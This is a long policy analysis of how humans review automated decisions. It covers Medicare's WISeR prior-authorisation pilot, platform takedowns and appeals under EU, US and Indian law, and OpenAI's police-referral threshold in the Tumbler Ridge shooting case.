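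Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot of prior authorisation, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state reviews requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS encourages the companies to use AI.

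CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the process. Software may approve a request, and CMS wants automatic approvals wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The company has three days to decide, or two if it confirms that a delay could seriously endanger the patient. A refused provider can resubmit as often as necessary and can ask for a peer-to-peer discussion when resubmitting. In Texas, a doctor gets that discussion before the refusal if the patient is privately insured, but only afterwards if the patient is on Medicare, because WISeR follows federal rules.

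Appeals also come late, because doctors and patients can appeal a claim only after it is denied, and there is no claim until the doctor has given the treatment. If the doctor cannot get approval, the patient must either go without the injection or have it, risk having to pay for it, and appeal if the claim is denied.

#### Delays and refusals in the first months

The companies often missed the three-day target at first. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more than it approved. The counts alone do not show how many refusals were wrong, and EFF opposes the way the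 programme works.

CMS's own letters support the complaints about delay. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, in February that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. CMS found that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Genzeon took responsibility and replied that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical faults that it said had not affected clinical review. The letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. But in an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

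Patients in the six states are now getting less of the care that the pilot covers. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared changes in those states with changes in the rest of the country to account for national trends. In the first six months, steroid injections near the spine fell by 15.0% and the other covered services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes prior authorisation a likely cause.

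Neprash says the study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also cannot separate refusals from requests that doctors never made because the process was too much trouble. Given the backlogs, some of the injections may have been delayed rather than missed. To find out how much of the reduction was waste, independent specialists would have to review the records of a sample of patients who went without.

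#### Legal status

The pilot has survived two attempts to end it in 2026. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. According to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, this opened the way to a repeal that opponents could not block by filibuster. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate rejected the repeal in July, 46 to 50, along party lines. A House committee had approved a ban on funding in June, but that bill stalled. In November the pilot was still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, and Congress could add a ban to the law that replaces it.

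### Why only refusals need a reviewer

California, Iowa, Washington and WISeR all let software approve a request alone but require a clinician for a refusal. The main reason is that the two mistakes hurt different people. If the software wrongly approves an injection, the insurer pays for it and so has a reason to look for such errors without being told to. If the software wrongly refuses one, the insurer saves money and the patient stays in pain. Requiring review of approvals would also make every patient wait for a doctor, even when the software had already approved the request.

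Wrong approvals can also cause harm. An unnecessary operation can lead to bleeding or infection, which is part of CMS's argument for WISeR. Customers also eventually pay for waste through their premiums. An insurer could track wrong approvals by auditing a sample of its approvals.

An insurer can also withhold care without refusing it, which is a more serious weakness in the rule. In Genzeon's 459 cases, providers had no refusal to contest while they waited for a letter. If software approves some patients' requests in minutes and sends similar requests to a slow queue, the patients in the queue are worse off even if a conscientious doctor reads each of their files. California, Iowa and Washington therefore restrict AI's power to delay care as well as to deny it, but it is harder to say when a queue counts as a decision to delay. A firm deadline deals with this better than another reviewer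 would.

An insurer can also accept a claim but pay less for it by changing the billing code to that of a cheaper service, a practice known as downcoding. Indiana and Illinois passed laws in 2026 that require human review of downcoding. Indiana's law applies when AI would otherwise be the sole basis for the change.

### When workload and pay favour agreement

Every law in the table would allow a well-qualified doctor to review far too many cases, provided that she opens each file. The California, Arizona and Texas provisions set no minimum time for a case. Arizona's requirement of "independent medical judgment" comes closest to preventing this, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a doctor who agreed with the software on 500 cases in a day had failed to judge each one independently. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians with plenty of time still gave up correct answers when the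 software disagreed, so a hurried reviewer is unlikely to do better.

Pay can also encourage refusals. Medicare pays its ordinary regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide, but it pays WISeR companies a share of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, puts the share at up to 25% and reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

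CMS has several safeguards. A company earns nothing from a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal, and it bears the cost of handling resubmissions. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company that is often wrong. It lowers the pay of companies with poor quality scores, though by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF.

The size of the reduction matters. Suppose, for example, that a company keeps 20% of savings and receives 100 doubtful requests for a $1,000 treatment, 30 of which meet Medicare's criteria.

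| What the company does | Refusals that stand | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the 70 that fail the criteria | 70 | $14,000 |
| Refuses all 100, and all 30 wronged patients get the decision reversed | 70 | $14,000 |
| Refuses all 100, and 3 of the 30 get it reversed | 97 | $19,400 |
| The same, with a 10% cut for poor quality | 97 | $17,460 |

In this example, the company earns the most when it refuses everyone and few people object. The payment cut for poor quality does not change that, but the threat of removal might if CMS's audits can find the 27 wrong refusals that nobody contested.

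The reviewing clinician may have a fixed salary and not know how much a refusal is worth to the company. But the company loses income when she disagrees with a recommendation to refuse, and it decides how many cases she gets, how to judge her work and whether to renew her contract.

Some evidence suggests that review can still work. The Medicare Policy Initiative cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84% after a physician had reviewed the ones that failed. If both figures describe the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that had initially failed, or 58%, so they were evidently not just confirming the first result. The 58% rate also suggests that the first check often failed requests that deserved approval, although some doctors may have sent better paperwork in the meantime. The figures cover one state for a short period.

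Regulators could collect this kind of figure routinely. Washington will require insurers to report the percentage of refusals that AI aided, which shows how widely they use it but not whether the doctors ever disagreed with it. It would be more useful to publish the share of AI-recommended refusals that reviewers reversed and the median time they spent on a case. An inspector could then start with insurers that have a reversal rate near zero and a median of two seconds. A stronger test would use seeded errors, in this case requests that plainly meet the criteria but arrive marked for refusal.

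### The insurers' case

Insurers argue that AI mainly speeds up approvals. The Texas Association of Health Plans cites one insurer's report that its approvals became 1,400 times faster, which would cut a week-long decision to about seven minutes. It also cites McKinsey, a consultancy, which estimates that AI could cut administrative costs by up to 25% and medical costs by up to 11%, and it expects the savings to lower premiums. None of these figures measures whether the decisions were correct. The argument about speed is still a good one, because most people whose requests meet the criteria gain nothing from a doctor reading them. In KFF's analysis, 69% of insured American adults describe prior authorisation as a burden.

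This argument supports automatic approval, which the state laws mostly allow, much more strongly than automatic refusal. The 11% saving in medical costs presumably comes partly from care that insurers would no longer pay for, and its value depends on whether the patients needed that care.

The other complaint is that state rules vary. RISE points out that an insurer operating in several states faces different disclosure formats, audits and reporting dates, on top of federal Medicare Advantage rules. A shared model law would reduce the variation, but industry representatives called a draft premature when a national body of state insurance legislators discussed it in 2025, according to the American Medical Association.

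Some of the differences have nothing to do with medicine. A steroid injection carries the same risks in Phoenix as in Houston, but an insurer needs a doctor licensed in Arizona to refuse it in Phoenix and one licensed in Texas to refuse it in Houston. The evidence standard would be easier to share, since California and Washington already require reviewers to consider the same three things. An insurer could adopt that list everywhere, along with the shortest deadline it faces in any state, and still assign each refusal to a doctor with the right local licence.

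## Online platforms: reviewing decisions to remove posts

Under most of the new insurance laws, software cannot refuse care until a clinician agrees. Social media platforms, by contrast, usually remove a post at once, and often a person reviews the decision only if somebody complains.

### One photo, from removal to restoration

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a dispute over a photo by a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes. Facebook removed the photo even though both nipples were blurred, which complied with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta.

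The report does not state how Facebook found the photo. If software found it, the software would have given it a score for nudity. A platform can set two thresholds for such scores, automatically removing posts above the higher one and sending posts between the two to a moderator.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles the photographer to an explanation, which must mention any use of automation. Under Article 20, the photographer then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely on automation alone.

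This rule covers only complaints, so a platform may remove posts without a person looking at any of them. The rule is also vague. A moderator who looks at the photo herself clearly satisfies it, while a manager who oversees complaint software and reads a few of its answers probably does not, though a platform could argue otherwise. Article 20 does not define the required qualification or list what staff must examine, and it requires an answer "without undue delay" instead of by a fixed deadline.

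Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator, whether or not they have complained to the platform first. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, asks the platform for the post and decides whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default.

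The photographer appealed to the Centre in December 2025. It recommended that Meta restore the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026, although platforms do not have to follow the Centre's decisions. The Centre takes 65 days on average to decide, within the DSA's normal limit of 90.

### Why platforms act before anyone reviews

A screening mammogram can usually wait a few days for a radiologist, but an intimate image or a video that incites violence can spread within hours. Removing it achieves much less once other people have copied it. A wrongful removal seems easier to undo, because the platform can put the post back.

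This reasoning is sound for a holiday photo. It is much weaker for posts that matter only for a few days, such as a wedding invitation, a report of a court hearing or an election appeal, because restoring them a month later undoes almost none of the harm from removing them.

The other reason is volume. When Meta changed its moderation policy in January 2025, it said it had been removing millions of items a day. At one minute each, reviewing two million items would take more than 33,000 hours a day. But some streams of removals are smaller, and a platform could review some of those in advance if it chose to pay for this.

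### What starts each legal deadline

Legislators have shortened the time available for review, in some cases to less than a moderator's shift.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content | The platform receives a removal order from a national authority | 1 hour | Whether the order is genuine and complete and identifies the right post |
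| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, intimate images | The platform receives a valid request from the person shown or her representative | 48 hours | Whether the request is complete and the image seems to match it, but rarely whether she consented |
| India, unlawful content | The platform receives a court order or a written notice from an authorised official | 3 hours, formerly 36 | Whether the notice is in order and identifies the right post |
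| India, intimate images and impersonation | The platform receives a complaint from the person affected or someone acting for her | 2 hours, formerly 24 | Whether the image appears to be of the kind described |

A public authority has already judged the content and must give its reasons, which makes the one-hour limit less risky. If the order contains an obvious error or lacks necessary information, the hour starts only when the authority has clarified it. The platform's reviewer has no time to investigate whether a clip of a gunman is propaganda or part of a news report, so she mainly needs to be on duty and know whom to call if the order looks wrong.

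Under the American law, nobody has judged the content before the removal request arrives. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the law also covers "digital forgeries", or deepfakes. According to National Law Review, a request must contain a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the requester believes in good faith that she did not consent, and her contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

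Forty-eight hours is plenty of time for a moderator to check that list. But even with more time, a moderator couldn't tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to its publication, so in practice moderators have to accept the requester's word as evidence.

The penalties also encourage removal. A platform that fails to comply risks a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable. The law firm Latham & Watkins therefore advises platforms to err on the side of removal unless the content is clearly lawful. This is sensible for real victims, but it also means that someone could use a false request to get a lawful picture removed, and the Act does not require platforms to offer the poster an appeal.

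The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has asked platforms to number each removal request and explain any refusal. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites people to report platforms that have not removed the image or responded after 48 hours. Both measures help the person who asks for a removal, but not a user whose post was wrongly removed.

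### India's three hours and the search for copies

India's new limits took effect on 20 February 2026. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update* (2026), which compares the old and new rules, warns that the new limits may be impossible to meet in practice. A technology lawyer quoted in The Straits Times' *India tightens grip on social media with new three-hour takedown rule* objects that the three-hour limit assumes "no application of mind".

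The Indian government could reply that its officials have already applied their minds. A notice must state its legal basis, the unlawful act and the exact address of the content, according to The Indian Express' *Why Kunal Kamra approached Bombay HC against Sahyog Portal, amended IT Rules*. It must come from a senior official or, if the police issue it, from an officer ranked Deputy Inspector General or higher. A more senior official must review the notices every month.

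That monthly review comes too late to affect a removal made within three hours, and there is a lot to review. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, or about 1,950 a day. The person who posted the content gets no hearing before it is removed, although India's older blocking procedure provided for one.

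The rules also require large platforms to search automatically for content "exactly identical" to anything they have removed under such a notice. Vengattil and Kalra report in *What is Modi's automated takedown law* that Meta restricted 41,357 items in India in the second half of 2025 and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of "100% identical copies" rather than to more legal requests.

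The youth wing of the opposition Congress party disputes this in court. In its petition, it lists a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute among the blocked posts, and claims that all they have in common is the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi. The legal news site LiveLaw has brought a separate case over three videos about Supreme Court proceedings. Two of them disappeared within 15 minutes of going online, according to NDTV's *On Automated Content Takedowns, Delhi High Court Seeks Response From Centre, Meta*. Both cases return to court on 18 January 2027.

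These claims come from one side, and a list of bad examples cannot show how often the system makes mistakes. But a person without legal training could check in seconds whether two posts are identical. India's rules already require "appropriate human oversight" and a periodic review of the software's accuracy, but they don't specify how many posts to review or by when. Reviewing a random sample would help a great deal in estimating the error rate. If all 400 posts in a sample were exact copies, the error rate would probably be below 0.75%. A rate just under that could still mean about 41,000 wrongly blocked posts in half a year.

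Meta could also afford to review every match before restricting the content. The 5.44 million restrictions come to about 30,000 a day, or 500 hours of work a day at one minute each. However, some copies of truly dangerous material would stay online while they waited for review.

### Language and local knowledge

A moderator who does not read Slovak can compare two copies of a Slovak post, but she cannot judge whether the post is hateful. Article 42 of the DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language, along with those people's qualifications, language skills, training and support. These platforms must also report how accurate their automated moderation is in each language.

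The Slovak campaign group digiQ complained to Appeals Centre Europe about posts that platforms had left up. Most were hate speech in Slovak that software had missed or that had never been assessed. The Centre disagreed with the platforms in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed, and in 64% of those brought by the Polish campaign group NEVER AGAIN.

These results don't show that platforms moderate Slovak worse than Polish, because each group chose which posts to dispute. digiQ may have picked clearer cases, while NEVER AGAIN concentrated on posts by politicians and other public figures, where hostility may be more carefully worded. A fair comparison would need random samples in both languages, judged by fluent readers with the same instructions.

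Fluency may not be enough either. Media Diversity Institute Global, a Belgian group, disputed posts that stir up hatred between Balkan communities living in the EU, and the Centre overturned 67% of the decisions it reviewed. A moderator who understands the language of such a post could still miss a reference to a massacre in the 1990s. Reporting under Article 42 would not reveal that gap, because a moderator can speak Croatian without knowing the history of the Yugoslav wars. Serbian and Albanian are not official EU languages, so platforms do not have to report how many moderators read them.

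Headcounts also don't show who reviews which posts. A platform can employ ten Slovak speakers and still send Slovak posts to someone who relies on machine translation. To judge whether the language qualification matters in practice, regulators would need to know what share of Slovak posts were reviewed by someone who reads Slovak.

### How often appeals succeed

Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. It saw the disputed content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of those (59%).

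| What users disputed | Cases reviewed | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed posts, all policies | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Removed posts, nudity and sexual activity | 229 | 48% |
| Removed posts, restricted goods and services | 100 | 65% |
| Posts left up, all policies | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Posts left up, reported as hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Posts left up, reported as misinformation | 310 | 31% |
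| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

In the other 7,378 decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, so the user won by default. The Centre rightly reports these separately, because adding them to the reversals would give a rate of 88%, which would reflect missing files more than moderators' judgement.

Users who win don't always gain much. The three campaign groups had more than 1,000 decisions between them, and the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out. Article 21 therefore gives users a useful independent second opinion, but the platform makes the final decision unless the user goes to court.

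### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

The Centre could overturn 52% of the removals it reviews even if far fewer than half of all removals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them by mistake. If users appeal one in ten of the mistaken removals and one in 200 of the other 95,000, there will be 500 justified appeals and 475 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would then reverse 51% of the appealed removals, although only 5% of all removals were wrong.

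The same 51% could come from a much worse platform. If 20,000 of the 100,000 removals were mistakes, the wronged users would file 2,000 appeals at the same rate. If users also appealed 2.4% of the 80,000 correct removals, they would file another 1,920. An outsider who saw only the reversal rate could not tell the two platforms apart.

The Centre's cases are a further selection, because it does not cover every policy, many users have never heard of it, and it can review only posts that platforms send or that it can still find online. Its reviewers can make mistakes too, or disagree with a moderator about a post that reasonable people could judge either way.

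Estimating the overall error rate requires a random sample of decisions, including decisions to leave posts up. In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. That is far below 52%, but at Meta's scale it would mean hundreds of thousands of wrongly removed items a day. The estimate covered only removals, and Meta did not publish enough detail for outsiders to check it.

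### Meta's different evidence standards

In that announcement, Meta also said it would require more confidence before removing content, and that in some cases more than one reviewer would have to agree. Its software had been searching for violations of every policy, but would now concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, Meta would wait until somebody reported a post. It had also begun to use language models for a second opinion on some posts.

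There is a simple rationale for different thresholds. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules, *S* the harm if a violating post stays up, and *W* the harm of removing an innocent one. Removal does less expected harm than leaving the post up when

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means *p* > *W* / (*W* + *S*).

If leaving up a terrorist video is nine times as harmful as removing an innocent one, the platform should remove anything with more than a 10% chance of being terrorist content. If removing an innocent joke is four times as harmful as leaving up a mild insult, it should remove a suspected insult only when it is at least 80% sure. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and this calculation works only if the software's scores are reliable probabilities. Still, a single threshold probably can't be right for both kinds of post.

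Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%. Meta took these measurements itself and had an interest in showing that the change had worked, but both figures moved in the direction one would expect from a higher threshold.

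The outside appeals cannot show whether Meta now leaves up too much. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 61% of Facebook's decisions to leave up alleged hate speech (385 cases) and 74% of Instagram's (565 cases). The rate was even higher for TikTok, at 83% (291 cases), although Meta's changes did not affect that platform.

In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would give more enforcement work to AI and rely less on outside contractors. People would keep the highest-stakes decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. This division is reasonable if the software does as well as the contractors in every language. Outsiders would need accuracy figures for each language to judge whether it does.

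Account appeals also get the least outside scrutiny. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. The people who decide these appeals at Meta may be careful, but hardly anyone outside Meta can check their work.

### One set of rules or separate queues

The best argument for uniform rules is equal treatment. Two users who post the same words should get the same result, whichever party they support and whichever moderator is on shift. Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints in a non-discriminatory and non-arbitrary way, which is hard to verify if each team defines hate speech differently. In India, part of the anger at Meta comes from suspicion that its system treats one party's posts differently.

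Platforms can, however, treat everyone equally and still use separate queues. Suppose a moderator spends 30 seconds on each post and takes them in order of arrival. An intimate image with 240 posts ahead of it would reach her after two hours, too late for India's deadline. A separate queue for such images solves this problem, and separate queues for each language send Slovak posts to people who can read them.

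Posts have to be sorted before they can be reviewed in separate queues, and a post can end up in the wrong one. In March 2026 a media development organisation asked Appeals Centre Europe to review a TikTok video in which a newsreader appeared to talk about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. The person who posted it had added an artificial voice and matched the newsreader's lips to it. The organisation had complained under TikTok's misinformation policy, but the Centre found a violation of the policy on AI-generated content. A moderator whose queue covered only misinformation, and who had no authority to apply another policy, could have cleared the video while following her instructions correctly.

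Small queues are also easily disrupted. If a platform has two Slovak reviewers and one is ill, Slovak users wait twice as long or get a decision from someone less qualified. A platform can limit these problems by writing one definition of each violation for all queues and letting any reviewer pass a post to another queue. It can also send some posts through two queues, without telling the reviewers, to see whether the reviewers in both reach the same decision.

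## Chatbot conversations: deciding when to alert the police

A platform can restore a post it wrongly removed, but an AI company cannot undo a police visit to the home of a user it wrongly reported. If the company fails to report a user it should have reported, somebody may die. Chats are also private, so outsiders cannot point out a dangerous conversation that the company's software missed.

### From a flagged chat to a police report

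OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, disclosed how the company handled chats in which it detected users planning to harm others. A small team trained on its usage policies reviewed the chats and could ban the users' accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might tell the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considered chats with ChatGPT uniquely private.

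Reviewers have good reason to treat threats against others differently from suicide risk. A potential victim can't protect herself if nobody warns her, whereas a suicidal user who fears a police visit may stop talking about her thoughts. But some people who plan to kill others also plan to die, so a reviewer can't always put a conversation in one category.

OpenAI made an exception for minors. According to *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, the company would first try to reach a distressed minor's parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

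Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism that many users were angry to learn that OpenAI scanned their chats at all. In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, the German technology site heise online asked whether OpenAI scans every conversation and which country's police would receive a report.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the procedure in more detail:

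1. Software flags an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. She can dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or escalate it.
3. A small share of cases get a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
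4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

This gives the reviewer a fairly clear evidence standard and an escalation route, but it does not set a deadline for a referral or identify who makes the final decision. Although users can appeal a ban, an appeal is of little use once a report has reached the police.

Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini, has a published rule for emergencies in which a government agency requests a user's data. Google may disclose information if it reasonably believes that this can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and the rule's examples include school shootings and suicide prevention. The rule does not cover reports that Google makes on its own initiative. OpenAI's similar policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) allows disclosure in an emergency involving danger of death or serious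 physical injury "to a person", which could include the user.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

OpenAI confirms that its abuse detection identified the account in 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explains in a letter to Canada's AI minister that after software detected the account, people reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but found no "credible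 and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

The content of the chats is less certain. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the shooter had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police. A later article in Mother Jones claimed that she had discussed attacking a famous real mall. Narcity's *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* notes that the Mother Jones article does not describe its sources. If the claim is true, she had named a target, and the decision not to call the police is harder to defend.

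OpenAI also had a general reason for caution. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports the company's view that too much enforcement can distress a young person and her family, for example if police arrive unannounced.

#### Who decided

The two sides in court disagree about who decided not to alert the police. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes thirty complaints by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replies that the head of global affairs had no part in the original decision and that public relations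 played no role.

British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, claiming that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI had qualified reviewers but gave someone else the authority to decide. OpenAI's account, if correct, would mean that its reviewers applied a faulty threshold as written.

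#### Why the threshold failed

The attack came almost eight months after the ban. US prosecutors have charged an American man with conspiracy and allege that he and the shooter discussed preparations on another platform, Discord, from November 2025. The reviewers may therefore have been right in June that no attack was imminent. A threshold that requires imminence gives reviewers no reason to report a serious but distant danger.

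The police also had information that would have made the chats more alarming. They had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and the RCMP has confirmed that officers once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew none of this. We can't tell whether a referral would have prevented the attack, but it would have let the police consider the chats and the guns together.

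After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

#### What changed

O'Leary also describes new referral criteria, which don't require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She writes that OpenAI would refer the banned account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. She promises direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds at which software flags a chat.

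A direct contact at the RCMP would have helped OpenAI in February. Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) reports that, two days after the shooting, OpenAI had to ask the provincial government how to reach the RCMP. The province says the company did not mention that it might have evidence.

Some of the new criteria date from several months before O'Leary's letter, so they apparently predate the shooting. The letter does not mention applying them to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to go back through every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP. The request was sensible, because a new threshold does not affect old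 cases unless someone reviews them again.

An official account of the decision may take a long time. British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June and later ordered OpenAI to produce documents, but the company is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation focuses on how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses, so it may not establish who decided against a referral. The province's attorney general has separately asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

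### A father's medical photographs

The New York Times reported the opposite error in August 2022. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the paper called Mark, noticed that his young son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs for a doctor to look at before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

Mark's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account. Google's software flagged them as possible child abuse, a human reviewer agreed, and Google disabled the account. Mark appealed and explained about the infection, but Google refused to restore it. The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for the contents of the account, and their investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had trouble telling Mark, whose email address and phone number came from Google and had stopped working when Google disabled the account.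 Google still did not restore it.

Google told the paper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. It had consulted paediatricians to help reviewers recognise medical photographs, but that made no difference here because the evidence that mattered was the nurse's request, the doctor's diagnosis and the prescription, which the reviewers did not have. Google could have asked Mark for these when he appealed, but instead the police established his innocence by searching his private files.

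American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, NCMEC, but largely lets them decide whether to report possible violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The company makes roughly two police referrals a day over violence, and the difference in legal requirements may partly explain the gap.

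### Imminent, credible or merely suspected

A single word in the threshold can change which cases reach the police. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted OpenAI's threshold as a "credible or imminent" plan, while O'Leary's letter has "credible and imminent". Reviewers would have to refer a believable plan for next year under the first wording but not under the second.

| Rule | Threshold | Who decides |
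|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | Reviewers assess the threat, and OpenAI may refer it |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not discussed target, means and timing | OpenAI, with expert help in difficult cases; no named final decision-maker |
| OpenAI, government requests | Good-faith belief in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury | OpenAI, after an agency asks |
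| Google, government requests | Reasonable belief that disclosure can prevent death or serious physical harm | Google, after an agency asks |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | The provider must report once it has the suspicion |

OpenAI's current wording still includes "imminent", but the company says it would now refer an account that it banned eight months before an attack. Either its reviewers now interpret "imminent" loosely, or they would see a more immediate danger in the same chats. Two reviewers could easily interpret the word differently, so worked examples would probably make decisions more consistent than adding another adjective to the wording would.

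Article 18 of the DSA requires a provider to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the EU country concerned when it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The threat does not have to be imminent. A provider that cannot tell which country is concerned must inform the authorities where it is based, Europol, or both. Providers do not have to search for threats, so a company that never looks at its users' chats will have little to report.

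Article 18 covers hosting services of any size, meaning services that store information for users at their request. Social networks and cloud storage clearly qualify, but a company that only provides an internet connection does not. It is less clear whether chatbots qualify, because they store what the user types but generate the answers themselves. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services covered and reports notices under Article 16, which also applies to hosting services. This suggests that OpenAI accepts hosting duties for at least some of its services, though the letter does not mention Article 18.

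The DSA did not apply to a user in Canada. But if OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat, as the plaintiffs allege, a hosting provider with the same evidence about a user in France would have had to report it.

### The cost of earlier warnings

With a lower threshold for alerting the police, reviewers would catch more attackers but also report many more people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers examine 100,000 flagged accounts a year, and 20 belong to people who will attempt an attack.

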